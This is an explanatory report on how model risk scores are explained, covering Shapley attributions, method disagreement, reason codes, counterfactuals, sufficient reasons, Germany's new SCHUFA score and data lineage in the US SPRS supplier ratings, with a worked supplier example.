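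*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data. The marginal version runs the model on cases that may not exist, such as a late payer in a safe country, and the model's output for such cases may mean little. The conditional version can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

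Merrick and Taly give an example of the second problem. A removals company uses a model that recommends every man and no women, regardless of lifting ability. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the marginal version gives all the credit to sex, while the conditional version gives sex and lifting ability equal credit, which makes a purely discriminatory rule look partly based on ability.

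Chen and colleagues argue that the two versions of Shapley values suit different purposes, in reply to some critics who see the existence of two versions as a fundamental flaw in using Shapley values to explain models. They tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and ranked each applicant's inputs by their attributions. They then set the top inputs to their average values one after another. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. In the second task, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking, because relevant genes that the model did not use also received credit if they were similar to genes it did use.

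Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or marginal version of Shapley values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one that the marginal version is right for almost every use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular SHAP program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default, and it calls the choice "not a settled matter". Two vendors that both advertise SHAP explanations may therefore be using different versions.

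Reviewers judging a model's recommendation first need to know what the model used. This favours the marginal version, though that version also misses something.

### Inputs that hide one another

Pratama and Tseng show the problem in a model that predicts loan defaults from 32,581 applications. They used SHAP to rank its 17 inputs. The loan grade, a lender's rating from A to G, came second, the interest rate twelfth, and a record of an earlier default sixteenth. In a simpler logistic regression on the same data, the interest rate and the earlier default were among the strongest signs of risk.

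Pratama and Tseng explain the difference by noting that the grade already reflects the interest rate and the borrower's credit history, so a model that makes good use of the grade gains little from the other two inputs. The rankings fit this account but don't prove it. Retraining the model without the grade would test it directly, by showing whether the other two inputs rise in the rankings. If Pratama and Tseng are right, an applicant's earlier default can count heavily against them through the grade and still barely appear in the explanation. That explanation would be faithful to the model but would mislead the applicant about why they were refused.

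Supplier scores often contain inputs of this kind. If a buyer added a credit agency's rating to the invented model, the retrained model might shift most of the weight from late payment to the rating. The reviewer would then see "poor credit rating" at the top of the chart and have to investigate the rating to learn whether it reflected late payments or the agency had confused the supplier with another company. A vendor can help by showing one total for each group of related inputs.

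Correlation can also put the wrong input at the top of the attributions. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system for scoring access requests and risk that correctly flagged risky cases because of behaviour but consistently attributed the flags to geography. Engineers spent time on the wrong input, and audit documents recorded the wrong reason. The team discovered the mistake when it changed the geography and the predictions hardly moved. This is one practitioner's account, with no data that others could check. Still, the error closely resembles the false "high-risk country" reason given for the invented supplier, and the test that exposed it takes little effort.

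*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that the difficulty is unavoidable and offers a proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs, one on the loan grade and the other on the interest rate. When the lender swaps one model for the other, the ranking must change, be wrong about at least one model, or leave some inputs unranked. A supplier might therefore receive a new main reason after a routine update, even if its records and score haven't changed.

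### When methods disagree

Developers often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score.

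Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. The two main attributions for the invented supplier order the inputs differently: payment, delivery, country against the spotless supplier, and payment, country, delivery against the pool. Their feature agreement for the top two inputs is 1/2, and their rank agreement for all three is 1/3.

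They then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on COMPAS records, German credit files, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the credit files, which have 20 inputs compared with seven in the COMPAS records, so the methods may disagree at least as much on supplier models with dozens of inputs. Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in their loan model, where SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. The input LIME ranked first, whether the applicant owned a home, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

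Practitioners had no good way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen people from universities and industry and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Averaging the explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Pratama and Tseng built their system to average SHAP and LIME, but concluded that when the two rank the inputs differently, the average reflects only how the software rescaled the numbers.

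Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Several of the six measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP measures the distance from a comparison group. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks and trains models in a way that makes the methods agree more. Agreement would spare reviewers some confusion, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

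### Deliberate deception

A vendor may also want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided real cases purely on race or gender, and disguised them so that LIME and SHAP produced explanations that made them look harmless. Both methods learn about a model partly from artificial cases, which often look unlike any real one, so a model can behave well on the artificial cases and still discriminate in real ones.

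The experiments used criminal justice, crime and credit data and show that such deception is possible, not that vendors practise it. The risk is greatest where the seller of a score also supplies the explanations and the buyer cannot inspect the model. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. Buyers can also avoid artificial cases by comparing the model's results for pairs of real suppliers that differ mainly in the suspect input.

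### What an attribution cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. Even when the vendor is honest and has plenty of computing power, SHAP can be no better than guessing for this purpose, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers any method whose contributions add up to the output minus a baseline and which, when a model only adds up separate effects, gives each input the attribution it would have on its own.

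A positive attribution does not mean that increasing the input would increase the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input. Suppose a score depends only on a supplier's debt. The contributions must add up to the supplier's score minus the average score, so debt gets the whole difference. That difference would be the same whether a little more debt would raise this supplier's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The problem remains with more inputs, although the argument is harder.

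Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it rules out relying on such inferences without further assumptions, but it doesn't establish that they usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and its proof requires inputs with a continuous range of values, though it would extend to inputs with more than a few values. It therefore doesn't cover the invented model, which has three yes-or-no inputs, but that model's attribution of 0.15 for late delivery was still a poor guide to how punctual delivery would change the score.

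Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether delivery matters to the referral, a buyer can change L to 0 and look at the score. That takes one run, whereas the attributions needed eight. Attributions are more useful when a model has 50 inputs and the reviewer doesn't know where to begin, as long as someone then tests the inputs with the largest attributions directly.

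### Comparing methods on known answers

Nobody knows the correct attributions for real data, so researchers sometimes create artificial data with known attributions. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created three tasks, each with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the answer. He trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods, including his own.

Katakam's method had the best overall rank correlation with the correct answer on all three tasks. However, LIME was slightly better at picking out the most important inputs when the underlying rule was linear, with 91.5% correct against 89.5%, and SHAP was ahead by a tenth of a point on one of the other tasks. LIME did badly on both nonlinear tasks. On two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults, all five methods scored almost the same in a test that removes the top inputs and retrains the model,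 and Katakam's came last on one of the datasets.

The invented tasks may also be unfair to SHAP. On the task where inputs worked in combination, SHAP gave about half of its total credit to inputs that had no effect on the answer, compared with 40% for Katakam's method. But he took the correct attributions from the rule that generated the data, not from the network. The network had fitted its training data perfectly, including the random noise, so it may have been using some of the irrelevant inputs. If so, a method that described the network accurately would score worse for giving those inputs credit.

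Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value on credit, health, income and fraud data. Again, no version was best on every measure, and none made fraud analysts' decisions more accurate. A buyer therefore has more to gain from finding out which version and comparison group a vendor uses than from searching for the best method.

### Why an attribution is not a cause

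An attribution describes how a model calculated a score, and the model may rely on signs of financial trouble that do not cause that trouble. Suppose the invented supplier takes out an expensive loan to pay all its creditors on time. Its risk score drops, but the company now has more debt and may be more likely to fail. The 1.6 correctly measured how much late payment contributed to the score, but it did not estimate how much late payment contributes to failure.

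The name "interventional" can be confusing because it refers to intervening on the model's inputs, which a computer can change one at a time. A real supplier that loses its biggest customer may start to deliver late and pay late together, and nobody can remove one effect while holding everything else fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a causal reading of the interventional version assumes the inputs can be changed independently.

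The conditional version is no closer to a causal account, since it credits any input correlated with the score. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for causes, but the user has to supply a diagram of what influences what, and different diagrams can give different attributions for the same model and data. To draw the diagram, someone at the buyer would have to know, for example, whether late payment leads to late delivery because unpaid subcontractors stop work, or whether a cash shortage causes both. A reviewer who knew that would already understand the supplier better than they could from the score.

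## Reason codes, counterfactuals and scores that can be added up by hand

American lenders explained scores long before anyone applied Shapley values to a model. A lender that refuses a loan because of a low score usually gives the applicant a few standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "too many recent applications for credit". Reason codes are easier to read than a bar chart, but the calculation behind them is close to a feature attribution and has some of the same problems.

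### How a score becomes a phrase

A traditional credit score gives each factor some points and adds them up. The Federal Reserve's official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule against discrimination in lending, describes two ways to pick reasons from such a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

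A higher score means more risk for the invented supplier, so here the buyer looks for factors that add more to its score than to the pool's average. In the pool from before, 90% of suppliers deliver late, 20% pay late and 50% are in high-risk countries, all independently. Late payment adds 1.2 to this supplier's log-odds but only 0.24 to the pool's average, an excess of 0.96. The excess is 0.25 for country and 0.10 for late delivery. The extra 0.8 for the combination of late payment and late delivery belongs to neither alone, so the buyer needs a separate phrase for it, such as "pays late and delivers late". Since 18% of the pool has both problems, the excess for the combination is 0.66. The four excesses add up to 1.97, the same total that the Shapley values divided for this pool. If a score only adds up separate factors, this calculation gives exactly the marginal Shapley values.

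Comparing the supplier with those that only just avoid referral gives different reasons:

| Reference group | Payment | Delivery | Country | Payment and delivery together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Suppliers that score 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Suppliers that score 0.18 or 0.21 | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.80 |

The suppliers at 0.21 pay late, are in high-risk countries and deliver on time, so late delivery is the main difference between them and this supplier. But they are rare, so when the buyer adds the suppliers at 0.18, which deliver late and pay on time, the added suppliers make up 36 of every 37 in the group, and late payment becomes the main reason. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only eight possible scores, but any lender that uses this method has to decide who counts as having only just passed. The method never gives the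 country as a reason, which is a clear advantage for a reviewer.

After ranking the factors, the lender discards the numbers and keeps the phrases. FICO (2013), the company behind the best-known American credit scores, published lists of its codes and phrases for lenders to use in refusals and customer service. It recommended that lenders consult FICO and their own lawyers before changing a phrase, so the wording is unlikely to be tailored to the case. "Pays creditors late" reads the same whether late payment accounts for most of the score or only just ranked high enough to be listed, and whether the supplier paid 31 days late or 200. If the model refers a supplier only when two factors apply together, and no phrase covers the combination, the reviewer sees two separate complaints and can't know that both were required.

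### The smallest change that alters the result

Instead of listing what counted against a case, an explanation can state what would have had to be different for the result to change. This is a counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations explain automated decisions this way, partly because it doesn't require them to disclose the model. The idea is to find the closest case to the real one that gets the other result. For a supplier *x* and a referral threshold of 0.40, that means:

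minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 0.40

Here *f* is the model, *x*′ is the altered supplier, and *d* measures how far apart the two are. With yes-or-no inputs, *d* can simply be the number of inputs that change. The invented supplier has three possible single changes:

| Change | New score | Still referred? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its creditors on time | 0.18 | No |
| Delivers on time | 0.21 | No |
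| Leaves the high-risk country | 0.50 | Yes |

Only the changes to payment and delivery are counterfactuals in this sense. Unlike attributions, counterfactuals depend on the threshold. If the buyer referred suppliers above 0.20, punctual delivery would no longer be enough to avoid referral, and if the threshold were 0.55, leaving the country would be enough.

A supplier wants to know from a counterfactual what to do next, while a reviewer can use it to decide what to check first. If the counterfactual is "with punctual payment, the model would not have referred this supplier", the referral depends on the payment record, so the reviewer can start there.

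### Which counterfactual to show

Two counterfactuals are easy to show side by side, but real models can have far more. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 435 ways to change two of them and 4,060 ways to change three, and many of these could alter the result. Distance alone is not enough to identify the most useful one. Some changes are impossible, such as making a company older or removing a genuine lawsuit from its record. Others take time, because a supplier that starts paying promptly today still has last year's late payments on its file.

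Rudin, who objects to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions, thinks counterfactuals have a serious weakness. A loan applicant might qualify by reducing their debts or by finding a better-paid job. The lender should tell them about the easier option, but only the applicant can judge which that is, and they may find out halfway through that they were wrong.

Wachter and her co-authors proposed offering several different counterfactuals. That helps the applicant, but someone still has to select them, and the selection can mislead. A vendor can hide how much a sensitive input matters by showing only counterfactuals about other inputs, even if all of them are true. It's better for a reviewer to see every change to a single input that would alter the result, if the list is short enough, or a note that no such change exists.

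### Facts that settle the result

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other inputs are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the invented supplier, it is late delivery together with late payment. With both, the score is 0.50 in a safe country and 0.62 in a high-risk one, so the model refers the supplier either way. No other pair of facts is enough. A reviewer who confirms both records knows that the model would have referred the supplier wherever it was.

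In *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026) compared sufficient reasons with counterfactuals on the Framingham score, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Doctors add up points for age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, using different tables for men and women, then look up the risk for the total in another table. A risk below 6% is low, 6% to 20% is moderate and above 20% is high.

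The researchers wrote the tables as logical rules and gave them to a program that can prove whether a result must follow from a set of facts. To find a sufficient reason, the program removes one fact at a time and checks whether the remaining facts still guarantee the patient's risk category. If they do, the removed fact is unnecessary. The answers are exact because the program uses the score's actual rules.

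Their worked example is a 70-year-old man with diabetes who doesn't smoke and takes nothing for his blood pressure. He gets 14 points for his age, 4 for high total cholesterol, 3 for his blood pressure, 3 for diabetes, and 2 for a low level of HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol. That makes 26, and 15 is enough for high risk. The program gave his age, blood pressure and diabetes as a sufficient reason, because a man with these three would still have 18 points even with the best possible values for everything else. Total cholesterol is not on the list, although it gives him more points than his blood pressure or his diabetes, so a doctor can't find a sufficient reason just by picking the largest numbers.

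This man has more than one sufficient reason. In the men's table, his age, blood pressure and total cholesterol guarantee 19 points, which is also more than enough. His age and blood pressure alone guarantee exactly 15. The program probably needed a third fact because it also allowed the patient's sex to vary, and women's points are different. As with counterfactuals, several reasons can be valid, and the order in which the program removes facts can determine which one the doctor sees.

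Bezerra and colleagues ran the program on all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs. They calculated counterfactuals only for combinations with moderate or high risk, since nobody needs advice on leaving the low-risk group:

| Number of facts | Share of sufficient reasons | Share of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 47.17% |
| 2 | – | 35.07% |
| 3 | 4.00% | 13.06% |
| 4 | 18.14% | 3.32% |
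| 5 | 25.15% | 0.54% |
| 6 | 35.97% | 0.84% |
| 7 | 16.05% | – |
| 8 | 0.70% | – |

About 82% of the counterfactuals change at most two facts, while about 78% of the sufficient reasons need five or more, so it usually takes fewer facts to change a result than to guarantee it. But the man in the example would need at least three changes, because he has to lose 12 points to reach moderate risk and no two changes he could make would remove more than nine.

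These percentages count every combination in the score's tables equally, however rare it is, so they don't describe the patients that doctors see. Bezerra and colleagues claim that their results improve clinicians' trust, but no clinicians took part in the study. A list of six facts may be too long to help a doctor or a buyer much, although it shows which records matter. A sensible compromise might be to show supplier reviewers the counterfactuals first and the sufficient reason on request, but the study did not test this.

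### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

The Framingham results show how a counterfactual can be bad advice. Age and sex never appear in the counterfactuals because the researchers treated them as fixed, but treatment for high blood pressure appears in 31.3% of them. In the men's table, a man on treatment gets two more points than an untreated man with the same blood pressure, so changing this input can lower his score only if he stops treatment. Stopping would lower his score at once, but his blood pressure would probably rise.

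The extra points make sense as a prediction, since people who take medicine for high blood pressure usually have a history of it. Suppliers can also lower a score without lowering the risk, as in the earlier example of the expensive loan. The invented supplier could quote delivery times three weeks longer. It would then count as punctual and score 0.21, but the goods would arrive no sooner. A buyer who gives suppliers counterfactuals as advice should first remove changes that make no sense and then ask someone who knows the trade how a supplier might fake the rest.

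### The case for models that people can read

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons are much easier to trust when anyone can check them against the model. Rudin would go further and use a readable model from the start. She argues that a dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version of her proposal would only require those who introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Buyers could write this requirement into their contracts with vendors.

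Her preferred models include scoring systems that use small whole numbers. The invented model looks too complicated for this because of its combination term, but the buyer can replace it with a card that gives 10 points for late delivery, 12 for late payment and 5 for a high-risk country, and refers any supplier with 20 or more:

| Marks against the supplier | Points | Score from the original model | Referred? |
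|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| C | 5 | 0.08 | No |
| L | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| P | 12 | 0.14 | No |
| L and C | 15 | 0.18 | No |
| P and C | 17 | 0.21 | No |
| L and P | 22 | 0.50 | Yes |
| L, P and C | 27 | 0.62 | Yes |

The card has no term for the combination, yet it refers exactly the same suppliers. Because every total is different, the buyer can look up the original probability, as doctors do with the Framingham score. The buyer can also work out the counterfactuals by subtraction. The supplier has 27 points and has to lose at least 8, so either punctual delivery or punctual payment would be enough on its own, but a safer country would not.

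A real model with 30 inputs may not convert so neatly. Rudin's argument about the many equally accurate models is a reason to look for a readable one, but it doesn't prove that one exists. On the EU tender data described earlier, the more complex model predicted better.

A readable score can also fail to explain its result. The Framingham score has always been readable, yet Bezerra and colleagues found that it left patients and doctors unsure which facts had settled the category and what to change. Their program gives post-hoc explanations, but it works from the score's real rules, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply. Her case is therefore strongest as an argument for basing explanations on the actual model, because people can then calculate whichever explanation they need and check that it is right.

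Another common objection is that people will game a score they can read. A buyer can reduce this risk by choosing inputs that are hard to fake, but may have to give up some that predict well. Germany's largest experiment with a readable credit score shows this and other difficulties in practice.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people. Banks, landlords and phone companies use its scores. On 17 March 2026, partly in response to European court rulings, SCHUFA introduced a consumer score that people can add up by hand. It runs from 100 to 999 points, and higher is better. Leitz, in *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*, quotes a consumer lawyer who says the earlier scores used more than 250 features, though mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* gives about 100.

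*Schufa-Score wird transparent*, in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, lists the new score's twelve criteria. Four measure the age of the person's oldest bank contract, oldest credit card, current address and most recent credit line. Three count activity over the past twelve months: enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, enquiries from phone companies and retailers, and new instalment loans. The other five are the longest remaining loan term, any mortgage or guarantee, the status of the person's loans, whether they have passed an identity check, and any payment defaults, which matter most according to the consumer finance site Biallo.

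A published example follows an 18-year-old who opens a current account with an overdraft, gets a credit card and moves into a flat. They start with 655 points. If they keep everything in order, they have 742 after one year and 789 after three. The example mentions no action that earns the extra 134 points, which presumably come from the contracts and address getting older and the applications dropping out of the twelve-month count. The main counterfactual for a young person is therefore "if you had done this earlier", which is accurate but gives them nothing to act on. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but an 18-year-old cannot have held a credit card for 15 years.

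SCHUFA says it replaced percentages with points for clarity. Points are easier to add up, but a person with 742 points can't tell from the total how likely SCHUFA thinks they are to default. A score can offer both easy addition and a risk estimate, as the Framingham score does by giving doctors a table of the risk for each total.

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that people made to German consumer advice centres between March and May. Vzbv, the national federation of these centres, chose detailed reports of particularly striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. Some people's ratings had dropped when the new system started, although nothing in their finances had changed. One man had more than €300,000 available, no debts and a score of 695. Another said the old system had upgraded him just one day before the new one marked him down.

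Being able to read the new score isn't enough to explain such a drop, because the explanation also requires the old score's formula. When people asked SCHUFA for reasons, some got only a general description of the method. One man knew that SCHUFA had the wrong information about how long he had lived at his address, but it would accept only an official certificate, which he had to pay for, to correct it. He also got no answer about where the wrong date had come from.

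Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. People asked what their flat had to do with their finances, and why they should lose points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone contract. Some told advisers that they felt forced to avoid such switches to protect their scores. The readable score thus encouraged behaviour that made people no better at paying their bills and may have cost them money. In Rudin's favour, people could object to these criteria only because SCHUFA had published them.

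### The scores that people did not see

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA was also supplying companies with more complex assessments. Hampel and Heck write in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt* that the company had for months given the impression that there was now only one score. The press release that launched the score began "ein Score" ("one score"). SCHUFA says on its website that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time.

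According to Mittelstand-Nachrichten's *Schufa-Transparenzoffensive*, SCHUFA has offered banks a mortgage score since the summer of 2025, calculates it differently from the new consumer score, and doesn't show it in the SCHUFA app. Some large customers can also buy summaries of a person's credit data for their own risk models. mobiFlip reports that the summaries can draw on a pool of 40 criteria.

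SCHUFA confirmed that it supplies both but denied having promised a single score. In wallstreet-online's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, a news agency report, the company says it has about 50 credit scores and wants to keep only a few. It expects the new score to account for about 80% of all its credit scores by the end of 2028. It argues that mortgages need their own score because the loans are large and run for many years. It describes its new mortgage score as easy to understand and promises to publish the criteria in the app once the score becomes relevant to consumers in the mortgage market. It also says that only a few large customers receive the summaries and that people can look up the underlying data.

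The figures partly support SCHUFA, which sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new consumer score about 300,000 times. But a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out, so being refused one matters more than being refused a phone contract. The summaries are harder to judge because, according to Mittelstand-Nachrichten, SCHUFA can't say how banks use the additional information. SCHUFA says banks use their own models and make their own decisions, so a customer could add up all twelve criteria correctly and still not know why the bank refused them.

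Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. Even full disclosure by a credit bureau would not explain a decision that a bank bases on its own model. The same gap could arise with suppliers, although these reports are about consumers. If a vendor publishes a simple scorecard but the buyer's software combines the result with other data, the supplier and the reviewer may both be reading an explanation of the wrong score. The buyer should therefore make sure the explanation and the referral come from the same model.

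## Reasons that point to records, sources and similar cases

The explanations so far all assume that the supplier's data is correct. To catch an error in that data, a reviewer needs to be able to trace a reason back to the record it came from.

### The parts of a data-linked reason

A data-linked reason names the value the model used, its source and its date, so that someone can check it. It is more useful if it also gives the normal range for that value and its effect on the score. The reason code for the invented supplier was "pays creditors late". Suppose the supplier's name is Velmar Fittings, and the buyer counts a company as a late payer if its unpaid bills are more than 30 days overdue on average. The data-linked version of the same reason might be:

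| Part | Entry for Velmar Fittings |
|---|---|
| Fact | Pays its creditors late |
| Value | Four unpaid invoices, on average 74 days overdue |
| Source | Credit agency file, company number 55172 |
| Date | Agency entry of 3 March 2026, copied on 1 September 2026 |
| Normal range | 80% of the buyer's suppliers are no more than 30 days overdue |
| Effect on the score | 0.62 with this fact, 0.18 without it (no referral) |

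The value shows how late the payments are, which the reason code did not. The reviewer can see from the date that someone may have paid the invoices since March. The effect shows whether an entry is worth checking. A busy reviewer can check the high-risk country entry last, since correcting it would not remove the referral.

The normal range needs some care, because the obvious choice is the average. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested whether it helps to build a model from inputs that people find easy to understand. Members of the public rated explanations about phone customers who might leave and people who might smoke. They preferred the explanations from models built from easily understood inputs when they compared two side by side, but didn't rate them significantly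 higher one at a time. The explanation template always described each number as above or below average, so the study can't show whether that comparison helped.

An average can mislead badly when the data are lopsided. If nine suppliers are 5 days late and a tenth is 155 days late, the average is 20 days. A supplier that is 15 days late would count as "below average" despite being later than nine of the ten. Stating how many suppliers do better is safer.

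### The wrong company

The reviewer opens the credit file and compares its company number, 55172, with the number on the supplier's contract, 38046. The file belongs to Velmar Fixings, an unrelated company. The buyer's software had searched the agency's files by name and taken the wrong result. The supplier, Velmar Fittings, pays on time. With P corrected to 0, its score falls to 0.18 and it is no longer referred.

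None of the earlier explanations would have exposed the false record, because all of them were faithful to the model. The false record also distorted the explanation of late delivery, which was recorded correctly. Compared with a supplier that has no problems, late delivery had an attribution of 1.4, because it was assigned part of its combined effect with late payment. After the correction, its attribution fell to 1.0, although the delivery records did not change.

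Reviewers can't catch every error by following a link. If a creditor had reported the invoices under the wrong company number, the agency's file would show the number 38046 and look correct. Velmar Fittings would be best placed to notice the mistake, which is a good reason to show suppliers the records behind their scores. A link is also no use if reviewers don't open it, and experiments described later show how much their willingness to do so depends on the effort involved.

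### Keeping the trail

Data lineage is the record of where a value came from and how it was processed. In this example, four invoices give an average of 74 days, that average sets P to 1, and P is used to calculate the score. At each step the software has to store the inputs, the rule it applied and the version of that rule. Otherwise, if the buyer raises the cut-off for late payment from 30 days to 90, nobody will be able to explain why P was 1 in September and 0 in October.

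Software that combines several sources also has to decide which records concern the same company. This step, called entity matching, failed for Velmar, and names are a poor basis for it. Suppose five other companies have names similar to a supplier's, and the software counts their late payments as the supplier's own. If each of the five has a 20% chance of paying late, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so a supplier with a common name would usually look like a late payer.

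SPRS, the American defence department's rating system, avoids this by filing each score under a Commercial and Government Entity (CAGE) code, which identifies a supplier much as a company number does. The department defended its matching in the final rule on using SPRS, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023). One objection was to the use of alerts from GIDEP, an exchange in which government and industry share reports of faulty and counterfeit parts, on the grounds that nobody can turn an alert into a meaningful risk score without studying the full report, including the supplier's letters. The department replied that it uses only government-generated alerts that explicitly give a CAGE code, and that SPRS does not search the text. Another objection was to the use of delivery data from a contract administration system that was not specifically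 intended to measure punctuality. The department replied that it uses only records with a CAGE code, a product code and a required date that it can match to an actual delivery.

These replies address mistaken identity well, but they address the objection about alerts less well. A code can show which supplier an alert concerns without showing that the alert was fair, and a system that ignores the text also ignores the supplier's account of what happened. Strict matching reduces the number of suppliers blamed for someone else's failures, but it also drops records without a code, so some suppliers avoid the consequences of failures that were their own.

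Each value also needs at least two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when the software received it. Suppose a company pays its invoices on 10 May, the buyer calculates its score on 20 May, and the agency updates its file on 2 June. The score was already wrong on 20 May, but the buyer had no way to know. An auditor who reruns the model in July will get a different score and, without both dates, can't tell whether the model or the data changed.

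In SPRS, a record's effect can change even if the record does not. NSLC Portsmouth gives the formula that reduces a record's weight over time:

weight = (1,095 − age in days) / 1,095

A year-old record therefore counts for two thirds of its original value, and an explanation of the score is exact only for the day the system calculated it.

### Where the trail breaks

A value that software calculates from several records can mislead even when all of them are genuine. Part of the SPRS delivery score is the average number of days late. When the department cancels a contract because the supplier defaulted, the system counts the delivery as 180 or 360 days late, depending on the type of termination. In NSLC Portsmouth's worked example, six deliveries have a weighted average of 99 days late. Two were for contracts the department cancelled, one of them a month before the delivery was due. The other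 four average 15 days late. A reviewer who saw only "99 days late on average" would assume the shipments were very slow and miss the more serious fact that the supplier had defaulted twice.

Other derived values depend on records that the supplier can't see. For quality, SPRS ranks suppliers of the same type of product and gives 100 points to the top third, 50 to the middle third and none to the bottom third. A supplier can lose 50 points because its competitors improved. But under the *Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System*, bidders can see only their own assessments, so the supplier can't check the ranking.

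The same record can also affect two suppliers very differently. SPRS divides most deductions by a scaling factor, which is the number of product types in each of a supplier's contracts, added together. In another of NSLC Portsmouth's examples, a supplier with a factor of 10 has four reports of suspected counterfeit parts. Scaling reduces the deduction for these reports from 93.6 points to 9.4. A supplier with the same reports but only one contract for one type of product would lose the full 93.6. Scaling makes the comparison between large and small businesses fairer, since a company with more contracts has more chances to make mistakes. But a reviewer who sees the four reports cannot tell how much they matter unless the reason also gives their effect on the score.

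A rating bought from a vendor can be traced only as far as the vendor. A reason can include a credit agency's rating and its date, but not the unpaid invoices behind it, so a mistake like Velmar's would be almost impossible to find. A buyer can ask the vendor for the company number it matched and for the main records that lowered the rating. Providing the company number takes the vendor almost no effort, and it would have been enough in Velmar's case.

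A reason based on missing data has no record to link to. Four of the ten factors in SPRS can only lower a score, and a supplier with no records for them gets the maximum for all four, a total of 220 points. SPRS also gives a small credit for a delivery that has no quality record after 90 days. Both rules are reasonable, but a clean record may only mean that nobody inspected. A reason that relies on the absence of a record should include the database searched and the date of the search.

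Some sources, such as an employee who reports fraud, have to stay confidential. The reviewer can still learn what kind of source it is, how old the information is and whether anyone has confirmed it. This is less informative than a link to the source, but it lets the reviewer distinguish a checked report from a rumour.

### Similar past cases

Software can also explain a score by example, showing the reviewer what happened to similar suppliers in the past rather than pointing to the supplier's own records. Reviewers may find it easier to think about five real companies than about log-odds, and they may remember details about those companies that the model was never given.

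The reviewer's impression depends heavily on which cases the software picks. The buyer's records contain 50 past suppliers with all three marks, of which 26 failed. The model treats all 50 the same as Velmar. If the software picks five of them at random, there is a 20% chance that at least four failed and a 15% chance that at most one did. So about a third of reviewers would see a sample that made Velmar look much riskier or much safer than the full record does. Showing the total, "26 of 50 failed", along with the examples would prevent this. Separating out the ten suppliers whose marks came only from empty fields would also help, since only one of those failed.

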